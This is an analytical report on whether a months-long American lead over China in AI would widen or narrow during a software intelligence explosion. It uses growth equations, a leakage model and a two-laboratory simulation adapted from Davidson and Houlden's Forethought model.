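# How a months-long US lead in AI could grow or shrink during an intelligence explosion

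## What a lead of three to twelve months measures

The companies that build the world's most capable AI models are mostly American and Chinese, and in recent years the best American models have come out some months before comparable Chinese ones. In this report, "the leader" is the side that is ahead and "the follower" is the side trying to catch up, where the sides are either the two countries or their top labs, depending on the question. A lead of three to twelve months could matter more in AI than in most industries. If AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up, the leader could make as much progress in those months as used to take years. The follower could also catch up, because the leader's discoveries tend to spread and a rival can sometimes buy or copy what it has not invented.

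As of late 2026, Chinese models trail American ones by "several months or more", as Kyle Chan put it in written testimony to a House committee in April. American laboratories report that AI already does part of their research. Nobody has shown that this has started a self-sustaining acceleration, and a rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it has not.

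### Compute and software

Compute is the processing capacity that a laboratory uses to train AI, run it and test new ideas. In practice, that means chips, data centres and electricity. Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a laboratory serves its customers and does its research on the same chips, so using more for one leaves fewer for the other.

A laboratory can also get more capability from the chips it has by improving its algorithms, data and training methods. This is called software progress, and it has been fast. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 a year.

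Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A laboratory that doubles both its chips and its software efficiency has four times the effective compute. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites estimates that compute was growing by a factor of 4.2 a year and software efficiency by a factor of 3, which it rounds to a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute. The paper estimates that effective compute rises a thousandfold from one generation of GPT models to the next, such as from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

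### The same six months, two different gaps

A lead can be stated as a lag or as a capability gap. The lag is the calendar time between the leader reaching a capability level and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference between the two sides' systems at one moment, measured in doublings or factors of ten of effective compute. This gap equals the progress the leader has made since it was at the follower's current level, so it depends on both the length of the lag and how fast the leader progressed during it.

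So a lag in months is hard to interpret without knowing how much the leader gets done in a month. The table gives the leader's effective compute as a multiple of the follower's, for three lags and three speeds of progress.

| Leader's pace during the lag | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year (the recent pace) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Three times as fast | 5.6 | 32 | 1,000 |
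| Ten times as fast | 320 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

The ten-billion-fold gain in the bottom right corner may be out of reach. It equals ten factors of ten, and Davidson and colleagues guess, with wide uncertainty, that software could improve by about twelve factors of ten in total before it hits physical limits. But a faster pace makes a large difference even in the middle column, where six months is about a sixth of a GPT generation at the recent pace and well over one and a half generations at ten times that pace.

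Conversely, a follower's lag can shrink even if the follower gains no ground. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is a year behind at the recent pace of progress. If both sides speed up tenfold and that ratio stays the same, the follower is soon only five weeks behind.

Gan gives an example of acceleration, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates. AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, and takes about 15 of those months to get halfway. When the leader is at the start, a follower six months behind trails by about 6 percent of the total distance. If the follower retraces the leader's steps exactly six months later, it will be at 29 percent when the leader finishes, so the same six-month lag will have become a gap of 71 percent, about twelve times as large.

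A measured lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. How long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level is a forecast. Gan distinguishes a further quantity, catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. In the model, a follower six months behind needs twelve months, because it draws 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries and has fewer of them left to learn from as it closes the gap. The 81 percent follows from the model's assumptions and has not been measured.

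Many public statements about the race compare test scores rather than using lag or gap. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, the difference fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in about a year. But two models near the maximum score on a test look alike however different they are on harder work. This may be part of why descriptions of the lead differ so much. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in *Fortune* in the month of Chan's testimony, reported on the latest Stanford figures. The two accounts need not conflict, because if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a lag of four to eight months is a factor of only two to five.

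### From Good's argument to the software intelligence explosion

The reason to expect a change of pace goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

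The argument is weakest at the word "unquestionably." Even if a machine can design a better successor, we don't know how much better the successor will be or how much harder the next improvement will get. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) took this to be the main issue and called it the return on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that splits an atom leads, on average, to k further neutrons, and the reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The Chicago reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because a small share of the neutrons emerge late. If they had all emerged immediately, with the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The outcome depended on whether k passed 1 and on how long each round took,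 and both matter for AI too.

The counterpart of k in current work is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, better software amounts to a larger research workforce on the same chips. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, because a doubling of effort more than doubles the workforce and the next doubling arrives sooner. If r is below 1, automation gives a burst of speed that fades. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the same loop, in which AI systems expand the effective research workforce and that workforce produces better AI systems.

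The loop closes at full research automation, when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. The literature often calls such systems ASARA, though it sometimes uses the acronym more loosely. Cunningham and colleagues caution that AI able to automate research might not actually do so, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs. The term "intelligence explosion" is even looser. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capability going to infinity in finite time, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes it as growth "beyond our comprehension", and Davidson and colleagues decline to set any threshold.

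Davidson and colleagues divide intelligence explosions by whether the AI improves its own software, the design of chips, or the factories that make them. Training a new leading model takes about three months, filling data centres with a new chip takes many months, and building a factory takes years. In a software intelligence explosion, progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, while the stock of chips stays fixed. This version has the shortest cycle, so it is the one that could plausibly finish within a lead of three to twelve months. Training time still matters, because six months is only long enough for two training runs of the present length, although improvements made after the main training take much less time, and the runs themselves might get shorter.

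Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to favour whoever already has the most chips and the best algorithms, which suggests the United States would benefit. China's industrial base would matter much more in an explosion that needed new factories, robots and power plants.

The speed of an intelligence explosion is disputed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a gradual view, in which going from human-level to far superhuman AI takes years, a rapid view, in which years of progress happen in months or weeks, and a third view, in which persistent bottlenecks limit the pace however much AI contributes. If the rapid view is right, much of the acceleration could happen inside laboratories before they release anything, and a lag measured from public models would then understate the leader's actual advantage.

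On present evidence, the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In their model, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since AI coding agents arrived. They stress how uncertain the calculation is, but see signs that the figure is rising.

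### Capability and dominance

A large capability gap would not by itself give a country power over its rival. Advocates of racing often have in mind a decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough to overpower all competitors. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether one more step in capability would provide it. Very advanced AI might well defeat an opponent with today's systems but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. Military strength may also still depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and overcoming a nuclear deterrent would take a very substantial lead.

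This seems right for the gaps that a few months produce at the present pace. It is less reassuring in the bottom row of the table, where a rival six months behind is far behind. Even then, the leader needs time to turn better AI into equipment, and the gap has to last that long. Gan's model treats a temporary lead as strategically valuable in itself, which Gan acknowledges is an assumption that doesn't follow from the model of technical progress.

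Economic advantage is even further removed from a lead in models. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI training, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs, and AI could improve quickly in the first without changing much in the second. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that American debate focuses on chips, leading models and cloud computing, where the United States is strong, and so misses markets that Chinese firms could penetrate deeply. Chan told Congress that Beijing's policy aims to put AI to use in manufacturing, health care and government rather than to build artificial general intelligence. A country could do well at putting AI to use even if its models trailed for years.

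### Three open questions

Whether a months-long lead would grow or shrink depends first on r, which measures how strongly software progress responds to research effort. One estimate that Davidson and colleagues cite puts r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both progress that fades and progress that accelerates sharply. Researchers can use growth theory to work out how each value would affect a lead, and simulations to trace the path over time. The estimates come from statistical studies that compare past gains in software efficiency with the research effort behind them. Human researchers made those gains while their supply of compute kept growing, so the estimates may not apply to automated researchers working with a fixed stock of chips.

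Compute can also be a bottleneck, because new ideas in AI usually need testing, and tests need chips. If research labour cannot replace compute, a million automated researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips. Economists measure how well one can replace the other by the elasticity of substitution, which is near 0 when labour cannot replace compute and above 1 when it largely can. The evidence comes from what laboratories spend on staff and computing, and from measurements inside AI companies of how much AI speeds up the work.

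If compute is the bottleneck, the number of chips each side has matters more, but national totals can mislead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* says the United States has about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure but finds no durable capability gap to match. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, gives one explanation in *Why America Wins*: each country's chips are scattered among many companies. By its count, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek barely 1 percent. A follower that pooled its chips better than the leader could narrow the gap considerably.

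The follower might also catch up by buying or stealing what it needs. It can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. It can steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model itself. Or it can buy or smuggle advanced chips, or rent them abroad. The evidence comes from companies' reports of copying, theft cases and records of chip sales, much of it from parties with a stake in the matter. For example, Anthropic, the American laboratory that makes the Claude models, warns in its scenarios for 2028 of a Chinese victory "on the back of American compute", but it competes with the Chinese laboratories it describes.

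The value of these routes again depends on the pace. Stolen weights give the follower the leader's model as of the day of the theft. The leader needs a year to pull tenfold ahead of that copy at the recent pace, and five weeks at ten times that pace.

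## What growth theory says about a head start

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it, with the usual gap between rival projects. He estimated that gap from six technology races between the Cold War superpowers. The runner-up was about 49 months behind with the atomic bomb, about 60 with missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads, and about one month behind in putting a person in space. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins, while over decades several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it lasts a year or so, a lead of three to twelve months may or may not be enough for the first project to finish before the second begins.

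Bostrom also saw that two projects can go through a takeoff at the same time without staying close in capability. In his example, the leader starts a year-long takeoff six months before its rival. Each project needs nine months to reach what he called the crossover, the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover.

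Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could give one side a decisive strategic advantage. He assumed a transformation like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. During the industrial era, he thought, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could plausibly have conquered the world. At the faster pace, the equivalent lead would be between four months and three years, and technological leads of that length are common. The argument depends heavily on the analogy, since no country in the industrial era ever had a thirty-year lead over all the others.

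### The diffusion objection

The usual argument against a lasting lead is that ideas spread. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) describes a view based on the economics of technological change, in which rivals invest, imitate and reallocate resources until the early advantage disappears, and the main uncertainty is how long this takes. Sytsma contrasts this with the view that an AI leader could entrench itself permanently, and builds a model of several interacting gaps in which either outcome is possible.

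One project could pull away from everyone else without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, contrary to a stronger version of the objection. The leader can use everything that others publish and add its own secret discoveries, so it can have the largest stock of ideas while producing only a small part of them.

Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) explains a different flaw in his argument. He had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead. He compares this to two identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90 percent of the leading car's acceleration instead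 comes from a wind that blows on both cars equally, the distance still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks a great deal.

How a lead changes when progress speeds up depends heavily on how much of the progress comes from public research. As a rough example, suppose the leader is six months ahead at the recent pace of tenfold growth a year, so it has about 3.2 times the follower's effective compute. Its pace then rises to ten factors of ten a year. If nine of those ten come from public research that both sides use, the leader finds the tenth in-house, and the follower's in-house work yields half as much, then after a year the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute. At the new pace, that is a lag of only five weeks. If nothing is public and the two laboratories are otherwise identical, the lag stays at six months and the gap grows to 100,000-fold.

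So the objection is strong as long as most progress is public. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, KatjaGrace (2014) observed that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in the same discussion that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but that without them he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

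The objection is weaker for a software intelligence explosion, in which the new ideas come from AI researchers inside one laboratory, which can keep them secret. A company that doesn't sell its innovations gives up revenue and may fall behind rivals that do, but a laboratory can avoid part of this loss by selling access to a model without revealing how it trained it. After correcting his mistake, Kokotajlo still thought that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single corporation a decisive advantage, though he gave no derivation.

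### Why an identical follower keeps the same lag

The calculations from here on are this report's own unless a source is named. They start with the simplest case, in which nothing leaks and the two laboratories are identical except that one started earlier.

Suppose that the speed at which a laboratory improves its software depends only on how good its software already is. If S is the level of its software, then

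dS/dt = f(S)

where f can be any function at all. Say the leader reaches some level on 1 January and the follower reaches it on 1 July. On 1 July the follower is exactly where the leader was six months before, and the same f governs what happens next. It therefore takes as long over every later step as the leader did, and it remains six months behind. This holds whether progress is speeding up, slowing down or doing each in turn.

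The capability gap is how much the leader has grown since it was where the follower is now. If the leader's effective compute grows by n factors of ten a year and the follower is T years behind, the leader has 10^(nT) times the follower's effective compute. If the lag stays at six months, the gap therefore grows from 3.2-fold at the recent pace of one factor of ten a year to 100,000-fold at ten times that pace.

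The lag stays constant only if the rate of progress does not depend on the date. If better chips become available to both sides in the same month, or a university publishes a method that both can use, the follower gets the benefit at a lower level of software than the leader does, so its lag shrinks. These shared gains are the wind in Kokotajlo's illustration. They are why a constant lag describes a secret, software-only race with fixed chips better than it describes the AI industry of recent years.

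A 100,000-fold gap in effective compute would also be a much smaller gap in ability, because effective compute measures what goes into an AI system, and ability rises much more slowly. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that each doubling of effective compute improves capabilities by as much as it has in recent years. On that assumption, doublings are a better measure of the gap in ability. A 3.2-fold gap is 1.7 doublings and a 100,000-fold gap is about 17, so the second is ten times as large as the first, rather than 30,000 times.

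A 100,000-fold gap is still large. It equals five years of progress at the recent pace, and Forethought counts six years from GPT-2 to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Forethought also cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a million-fold increase might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. If the AI started out equal to a top human expert, Forethought suggests that each copy would surpass that expert by about three times the gap between the expert and a median one. Nobody can test this yet, and the relation between compute and ability may change at levels of compute that no one has reached.

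### Returns to research below, at and above 1

The lag stays constant whatever f is, but the gap depends on its shape. Forethought uses a standard form from growth economics:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R is the research input, a mix of research labour and compute for experiments, and a is a constant. The exponent λ sets the penalty for working in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the research input doubles the speed, while at λ = 0.5 it raises the speed by only 41 percent, because some of the work overlaps or has to wait for other work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

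Once research is automated, labour grows in proportion to S. If labour has weight α in the mixture and the number of chips is fixed, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λα−β). This rate rises as software improves if r = λα/β is greater than 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before.

The table shows the gap between two identical laboratories when the follower automates its research six months after the leader, a lag that is the same in every cell. The leader's first doubling takes a month, and λα is 0.5. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 9 percent longer than the last, and at r = 1.2, each takes about 6 percent less time.

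| Months since the leader automated | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 64 | 140 |
| 9 | 17 | 64 | 510 |
| 12 | 11 | 64 | 4,900 |
| 15 | 8 | 64 | 880,000 |

With r below 1, the burst of speed from automation fades and the gap closes slowly, without the follower doing anything special. At the recent pace, a six-month lead meant a 3.2-fold gap, and at r = 0.8 the gap takes almost three years to shrink back to that size. A leader could therefore hold an unusual advantage for a long time even without self-sustaining acceleration.

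When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the gap stays constant. Cunningham and colleagues call this case a knife-edge because any change in conditions would make growth speed up or slow down. They add that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Self-sustaining acceleration in AI would have to come from the added feedback loop of AI doing the research.

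When r is above 1, software reaches infinity in the equation at a definite date, which for r = 1.2 in the table is just before month 18. Bostrom gave a similar example in 2014, in which outside effort had been doubling an AI's capability every 18 months. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. At that moment, a follower six months behind on the same curve would have improved not quite fourfold since its own crossover. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the right-hand column is a guide only until some part of the model no longer holds.

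### The software ceiling

The supply of possible improvements could run out. Forethought assumes a software ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the AI that first automates research, and calls this distance a massive remaining uncertainty. In its model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.

Progress stops accelerating once r falls to 1. If r starts at r₀, this happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling. Progress therefore accelerates for the first half of the doublings if r starts at 2, but only for the first sixth if it starts at 1.2. If the ceiling is twelve factors of ten away, that first sixth amounts to a hundredfold improvement. After that, software continues to improve, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

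The gap keeps widening for a while after the leader starts to slow, because the follower is still on the earlier, slower part of the curve. It peaks when the follower is growing as fast as the leader, and then shrinks. An identical follower reaches the ceiling one lag after the leader. If the leader's whole climb to the ceiling takes less time than the lag, the gap reaches the full distance to the ceiling before the follower has automated anything. That distance is at least a million-fold on Forethought's range of estimates.

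If software progress has a ceiling, a software lead between identical laboratories is temporary, and its importance depends on what the leader can do before the follower catches up. A month-by-month simulation of two laboratories can show the lead growing and then shrinking, but the timing depends on how r declines. Forethought says its assumption about that decline could be too aggressive or too conservative.

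### A follower with fewer chips

Chinese and American laboratories don't have equal compute, so the follower is unlikely to be identical to the leader. A laboratory with twice the chips can run twice as many AI researchers and give them twice as much compute for experiments. That doubles the research input R, which in Forethought's equation multiplies research speed by 2^λ. More generally, research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power λ.

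This holds even if labour is a poor substitute for compute, because both inputs grow in the same proportion and their mix doesn't change. A compute bottleneck changes the shape of the curve that the laboratories follow, and might flatten it a lot, but the ratio between the laboratories' speeds at any given level of software stays the same.

A follower with less compute therefore goes through the same levels of software as the leader, only more slowly. Let m be the speed ratio. If the leader takes a time t to reach some level after automating its research, the follower takes m × t. It also started later, so

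lag at that level = starting lag + (m − 1) × t

For example, suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute and starts six months ahead. With λ at 0.5, m is about 3.2, so a level that takes the leader six months takes the follower 19. Because the follower also started six months later, it reaches that level 19 months after the leader, and the lag has grown from 6 months to 19. With λ at 0.3 the lag would be 12 months, and with λ at 0.7 it would be 30. The tenfold American advantage in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* is between countries, but the formula uses the ratio between two laboratories' research compute, which could be much smaller or larger.

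The longer an intelligence explosion lasts, the more an advantage in chips matters relative to a head start. If the leader reaches its goal in a month, a speed ratio of 3.2 adds only about two months to the follower's lag, so the starting lead matters more. If the leader takes two years, the same ratio adds more than four years.

Strictly speaking, the formula compares levels of software. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute also gets a weaker model from the same software, so it needs software ten times as efficient as the leader's to match the leader's model. That lengthens the lag further. Once both sides reach the ceiling and have the best possible software, their effective compute still differs by the ratio of their training compute, and the follower can catch up only by getting more chips.

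### Leakage

So far the follower has learned nothing from the leader. In practice researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and models and their outputs can be copied. The simplest way to add this is to let the follower recover a fixed share of the remaining gap each year. Let G be the gap in factors of ten, d the number of factors of ten a year by which the leader would outpace the follower if nothing leaked, and ℓ the leakage rate. Then

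dG/dt = d − ℓ × G

When the gap is small, there is little to copy, so little leaks and the gap grows. As the gap widens, there is more to copy, and leakage rises until it cancels the leader's extra growth. The gap then settles at d/ℓ, the leader's extra growth rate divided by the leakage rate.

Suppose the leader would pull ahead by a factor of ten a year without leaks, and leaks close half of the gap every six months. Then ℓ is about 1.39 a year, and the gap settles at 0.72 factors of ten, or roughly fivefold. If the leader grows a hundredfold a year and the follower would grow tenfold on its own, the lag settles at a little over four months and never gets longer, even if the leader is permanently faster.

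If both sides speed up tenfold while leakage stays the same, the lag still settles at four months, but the gap settles at about 16 million-fold (7.2 factors of ten). If leakage also speeds up tenfold, the gap stays at fivefold and the lag shrinks to about two weeks. Whether leakage keeps up with research therefore matters as much as how large it is today.

Kokotajlo thought that leaks and espionage would not keep up if AI research became ten times faster, because they depend on people and institutions that would not speed up as much. He was not sure this would be enough to offset the automatic shrinking of leads. AI also seems likely to help both with stealing secrets and with guarding them, and theory gives no reason to expect either effect to be larger.

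Even with fast leakage, the gap takes time to reach its final size. If half of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude, leaks every six months, it gets only halfway there in the first six months. A leader that started level with its rival and, before leakage, outgrew it by ten orders of magnitude a year would then be about 4,000-fold ahead. This is far below the final lead of 16 million-fold, though still much larger than any lead in the present race.

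The formula's least realistic assumption is that a follower copies a fixed share of the gap, which implies that it copies more the further behind it is. Bostrom compared the follower to a cyclist who rides in the shelter of those in front and loses that shelter by dropping too far back. A lab that is far behind may not understand the leader's methods, or may lack the chips and tools they require. If there is a limit to how much a follower can absorb in a year, the gap settles only while the leader's extra growth is below that limit. For example, a follower that can absorb two factors of ten a year will hold its position if the leader's own growth is faster by one factor of ten a year, but if it is faster by ten, the gap will widen by eight factors of ten every year.

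## Simulations of a software-only intelligence explosion

The equations show how a lead can widen and then shrink, but dating those changes requires estimates of the inputs. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated them in August 2025, in Forethought's paper on the size of a software intelligence explosion. Four months later, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) took a different approach to the same question. Both models follow a single laboratory, so neither gives the size of a lead, but Davidson and Houlden's is simple enough to run twice, once for a leader and once for a follower that starts later.

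### How Davidson and Houlden's model works

The simulation starts when a laboratory deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold. The laboratory's compute then stays constant, and nobody slows the work down to understand it, make it safe or assess the legal risks.

Software then improves according to the growth equation in the previous section. Because better software means more research labour, Davidson and Houlden can reduce the equation to a rule for how long each doubling takes:

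next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p, which equals λα in the earlier notation, is the number of times the pace of progress would double if the laboratory suddenly doubled its research labour. The median estimate of p is 0.3, so doubling the labour would make progress 23 percent faster. When r is 1.2, the exponent is −0.05, so the next doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the last. The model then subtracts a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the software ceiling, and applies the rule again.

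Doublings in this model differ from the doublings of effective compute used so far. An improvement counts as one doubling if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months on this measure. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves only about every six months, but Forethought uses a faster rate because it treats a smarter model as worth more than a second copy of the old one.

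In the online discussion of the paper, a reader objected to that conversion, suggesting that a few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI researchers might make discoveries that no number of human-level researchers could make by working in parallel. Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from smarter AI and that this was a big source of uncertainty. The model also overestimates what adding more copies could achieve, and he argued that this roughly offsets the error of treating smarter researchers as extra copies.

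### Where the inputs come from

Davidson and Houlden draw each input at random from a range, run the simulation, and repeat this many times.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the software ceiling, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

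The initial speed-up is how much the pace of progress jumps on the day research is fully automated. Five AI researchers whose views the paper uses expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. If half of recent progress came from software, that average implies a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied a factor of 28. The growth equation gives 15, because 30 times as many researchers raise the pace 2.8-fold and thinking 30 times as fast raises it another 5.5-fold. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

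The figure of 15 depends on how well labour can replace compute. The model sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, so extra labour always helps, even if each laboratory has a million researchers for every experiment it can run. But at an elasticity of 0.5, if labour and compute start out equally important, even unlimited labour can only double the research input, so the pace of progress at most doubles. Statistical evidence on the elasticity is mixed, and a severe compute bottleneck would put the speed-up at or below the bottom of the range in the table.

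The distance to the ceiling is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the human brain does about 10^24 computing operations over 30 years of learning. They assume that the first AI to automate research needs 10^28 for its training, which makes it about 10,000 times less efficient than the brain, with a range from 100 to a million. They then add a further factor of 10^4 to 10^10 for improvements on the brain. One such improvement is more training. By their count, the brain has around 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years. They think fixing this could bring a gain of 10 to 100,000 times.

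Some of the other gains are little more than guesses. A reader asked why the paper included only a 3- to 30-fold gain from fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm, when known physical limits would permit far more. Davidson replied that he had asked various people to guess, that this part of the estimate was especially ungrounded, and that the true uncertainty about the ceiling was much wider than the model's range. Another reader added up the high estimates and got 14 orders of magnitude above the brain, rather than the paper's 12. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the simulation's figure of 10 orders of magnitude, which he had chosen to avoid counting some gains twice.

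### Years of progress in one year

At least three years of AI progress happen within one year in 57 percent of the simulations, and within four months in 41 percent. At least ten years of progress happen within one year in 18 percent, and within four months in 12 percent. A year of progress here means a year of total progress at the recent pace, from chips and software together, so the laboratory has to make six years of software progress to gain three years in all.

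Forethought concludes that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. This is slower than Bostrom's takeoff of days or weeks, but much faster than the sceptics Erdil and Barnett expect. They doubt that a software explosion would last for more than a factor of ten.

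In the discussion, a reader argued that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs justified, and that many people would take a 40-page paper with a statistical simulation as stronger evidence than it was. Davidson answered that the model was very simple, that the paper rounded its main results to one significant figure, and that writing out the assumptions lets others replace them with their own. He also removed the word "exactly" from a description of how big the explosion would be. Both have a point. The percentages are how often an outcome occurs when the inputs are drawn from the paper's ranges, and nobody has shown that those ranges are right. But the model is useful for working out what follows from a given set of inputs, including the size of a lead.

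### Two laboratories

The following two-laboratory run is our own illustration, using Davidson and Houlden's published pseudocode. The initial speed-up is 8, so a doubling that used to take three months takes about 11 days. Both laboratories have an r of 1.2, a p of 0.3 and a ceiling 33 doublings (about ten orders of magnitude) away. They have equal compute and learn nothing from each other.

The leader automates its research in month 0. A follower six months behind starts two doublings back, because progress before automation was one doubling every three months. The follower continues at that pace until month 6, when it automates its own research and begins to repeat what the leader did. The table shows the gap in doublings for followers that start three, six and twelve months behind.

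| Month | Leader's doublings since month 0 | Gap, 3-month lead | Gap, 6-month lead | Gap, 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| 6 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 16.1 | 18.1 |
| 9 | 20.3 | 4.2 | 11.6 | 21.3 |
| 12 | 22.5 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 22.5 |
| 18 | 24.8 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| 24 | 26.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

With a six-month lead, the software gap grows eightfold in six months and then takes about a year to shrink back. At its widest, it equals four years of software progress at the pace before automation. It stays above ten doublings for almost seven months, and by month 19 it is smaller than it was before the leader automated anything. The follower stays six months behind throughout because the two laboratories are identical.

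The gap peaks when the follower automates its research. Until then the leader is doubling its software roughly every ten to sixteen days and the follower every three months. Afterwards the follower is on the fast early part of the curve, while the leader has reached the slower part. With a lead of only three months, the leader is still slightly faster when the follower automates, so the gap widens very slightly for a few more weeks.

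Nearly all of the leader's speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, and very little comes from progress feeding on itself. With r starting at 1.2, the leader's doubling time falls from 11 days to 10 by the seventh doubling, then lengthens because r has dropped below 1. By the end of the first year a doubling takes more than seven weeks, and from month 15 the leader's software improves more slowly than it did before automation. The leader makes 2.8 years of total progress in the first year, slightly less than the three years that more than half of the paper's simulations exceeded.

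The sudden jump also exaggerates how much the gap grows. In practice, AI would speed up research considerably before fully automating it. If both laboratories were already working at four times the old pace, a six-month lag would mean a gap of eight doublings at month 0 instead of two. The peak would still be 16 doublings if the leader's next six months went as in the table, because in month 6 the follower is where the leader was in month 0, whatever the earlier pace. Gradual automation therefore makes the lead widen earlier, when outsiders may not yet think an intelligence explosion has started.

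### A follower with less compute

If the leader has three times the follower's compute and λ is 0.6, the value implied by the paper's median inputs, the speed ratio is about 1.9. The leader needs just under six months to gain 16 doublings, and the follower needs just over eleven. Since the follower also starts six months later, it reaches that level about eleven months after the leader. The lag has almost doubled by then, and it grows to 16 months at 22 doublings.

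The gap still peaks at 16 doublings in month 6, because the follower's compute only starts to matter once the follower has automated its research. But the gap then closes more slowly. It is 13 doublings at month 12, twice as many as with equal compute, and still above five at month 24. In this run, the leader's compute advantage keeps it far ahead for longer but doesn't raise the peak, which depends on the head start.

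The assumption that compute stays fixed also matters more after the peak than before it. In the online discussion, a reader pointed out that laboratories would probably multiply their compute two- to fourfold every year during the explosion. Davidson estimated that tripling compute would make the later part of the explosion two to three times as fast. He thought this would add little to the total progress, because progress slows quickly once r is below 1.

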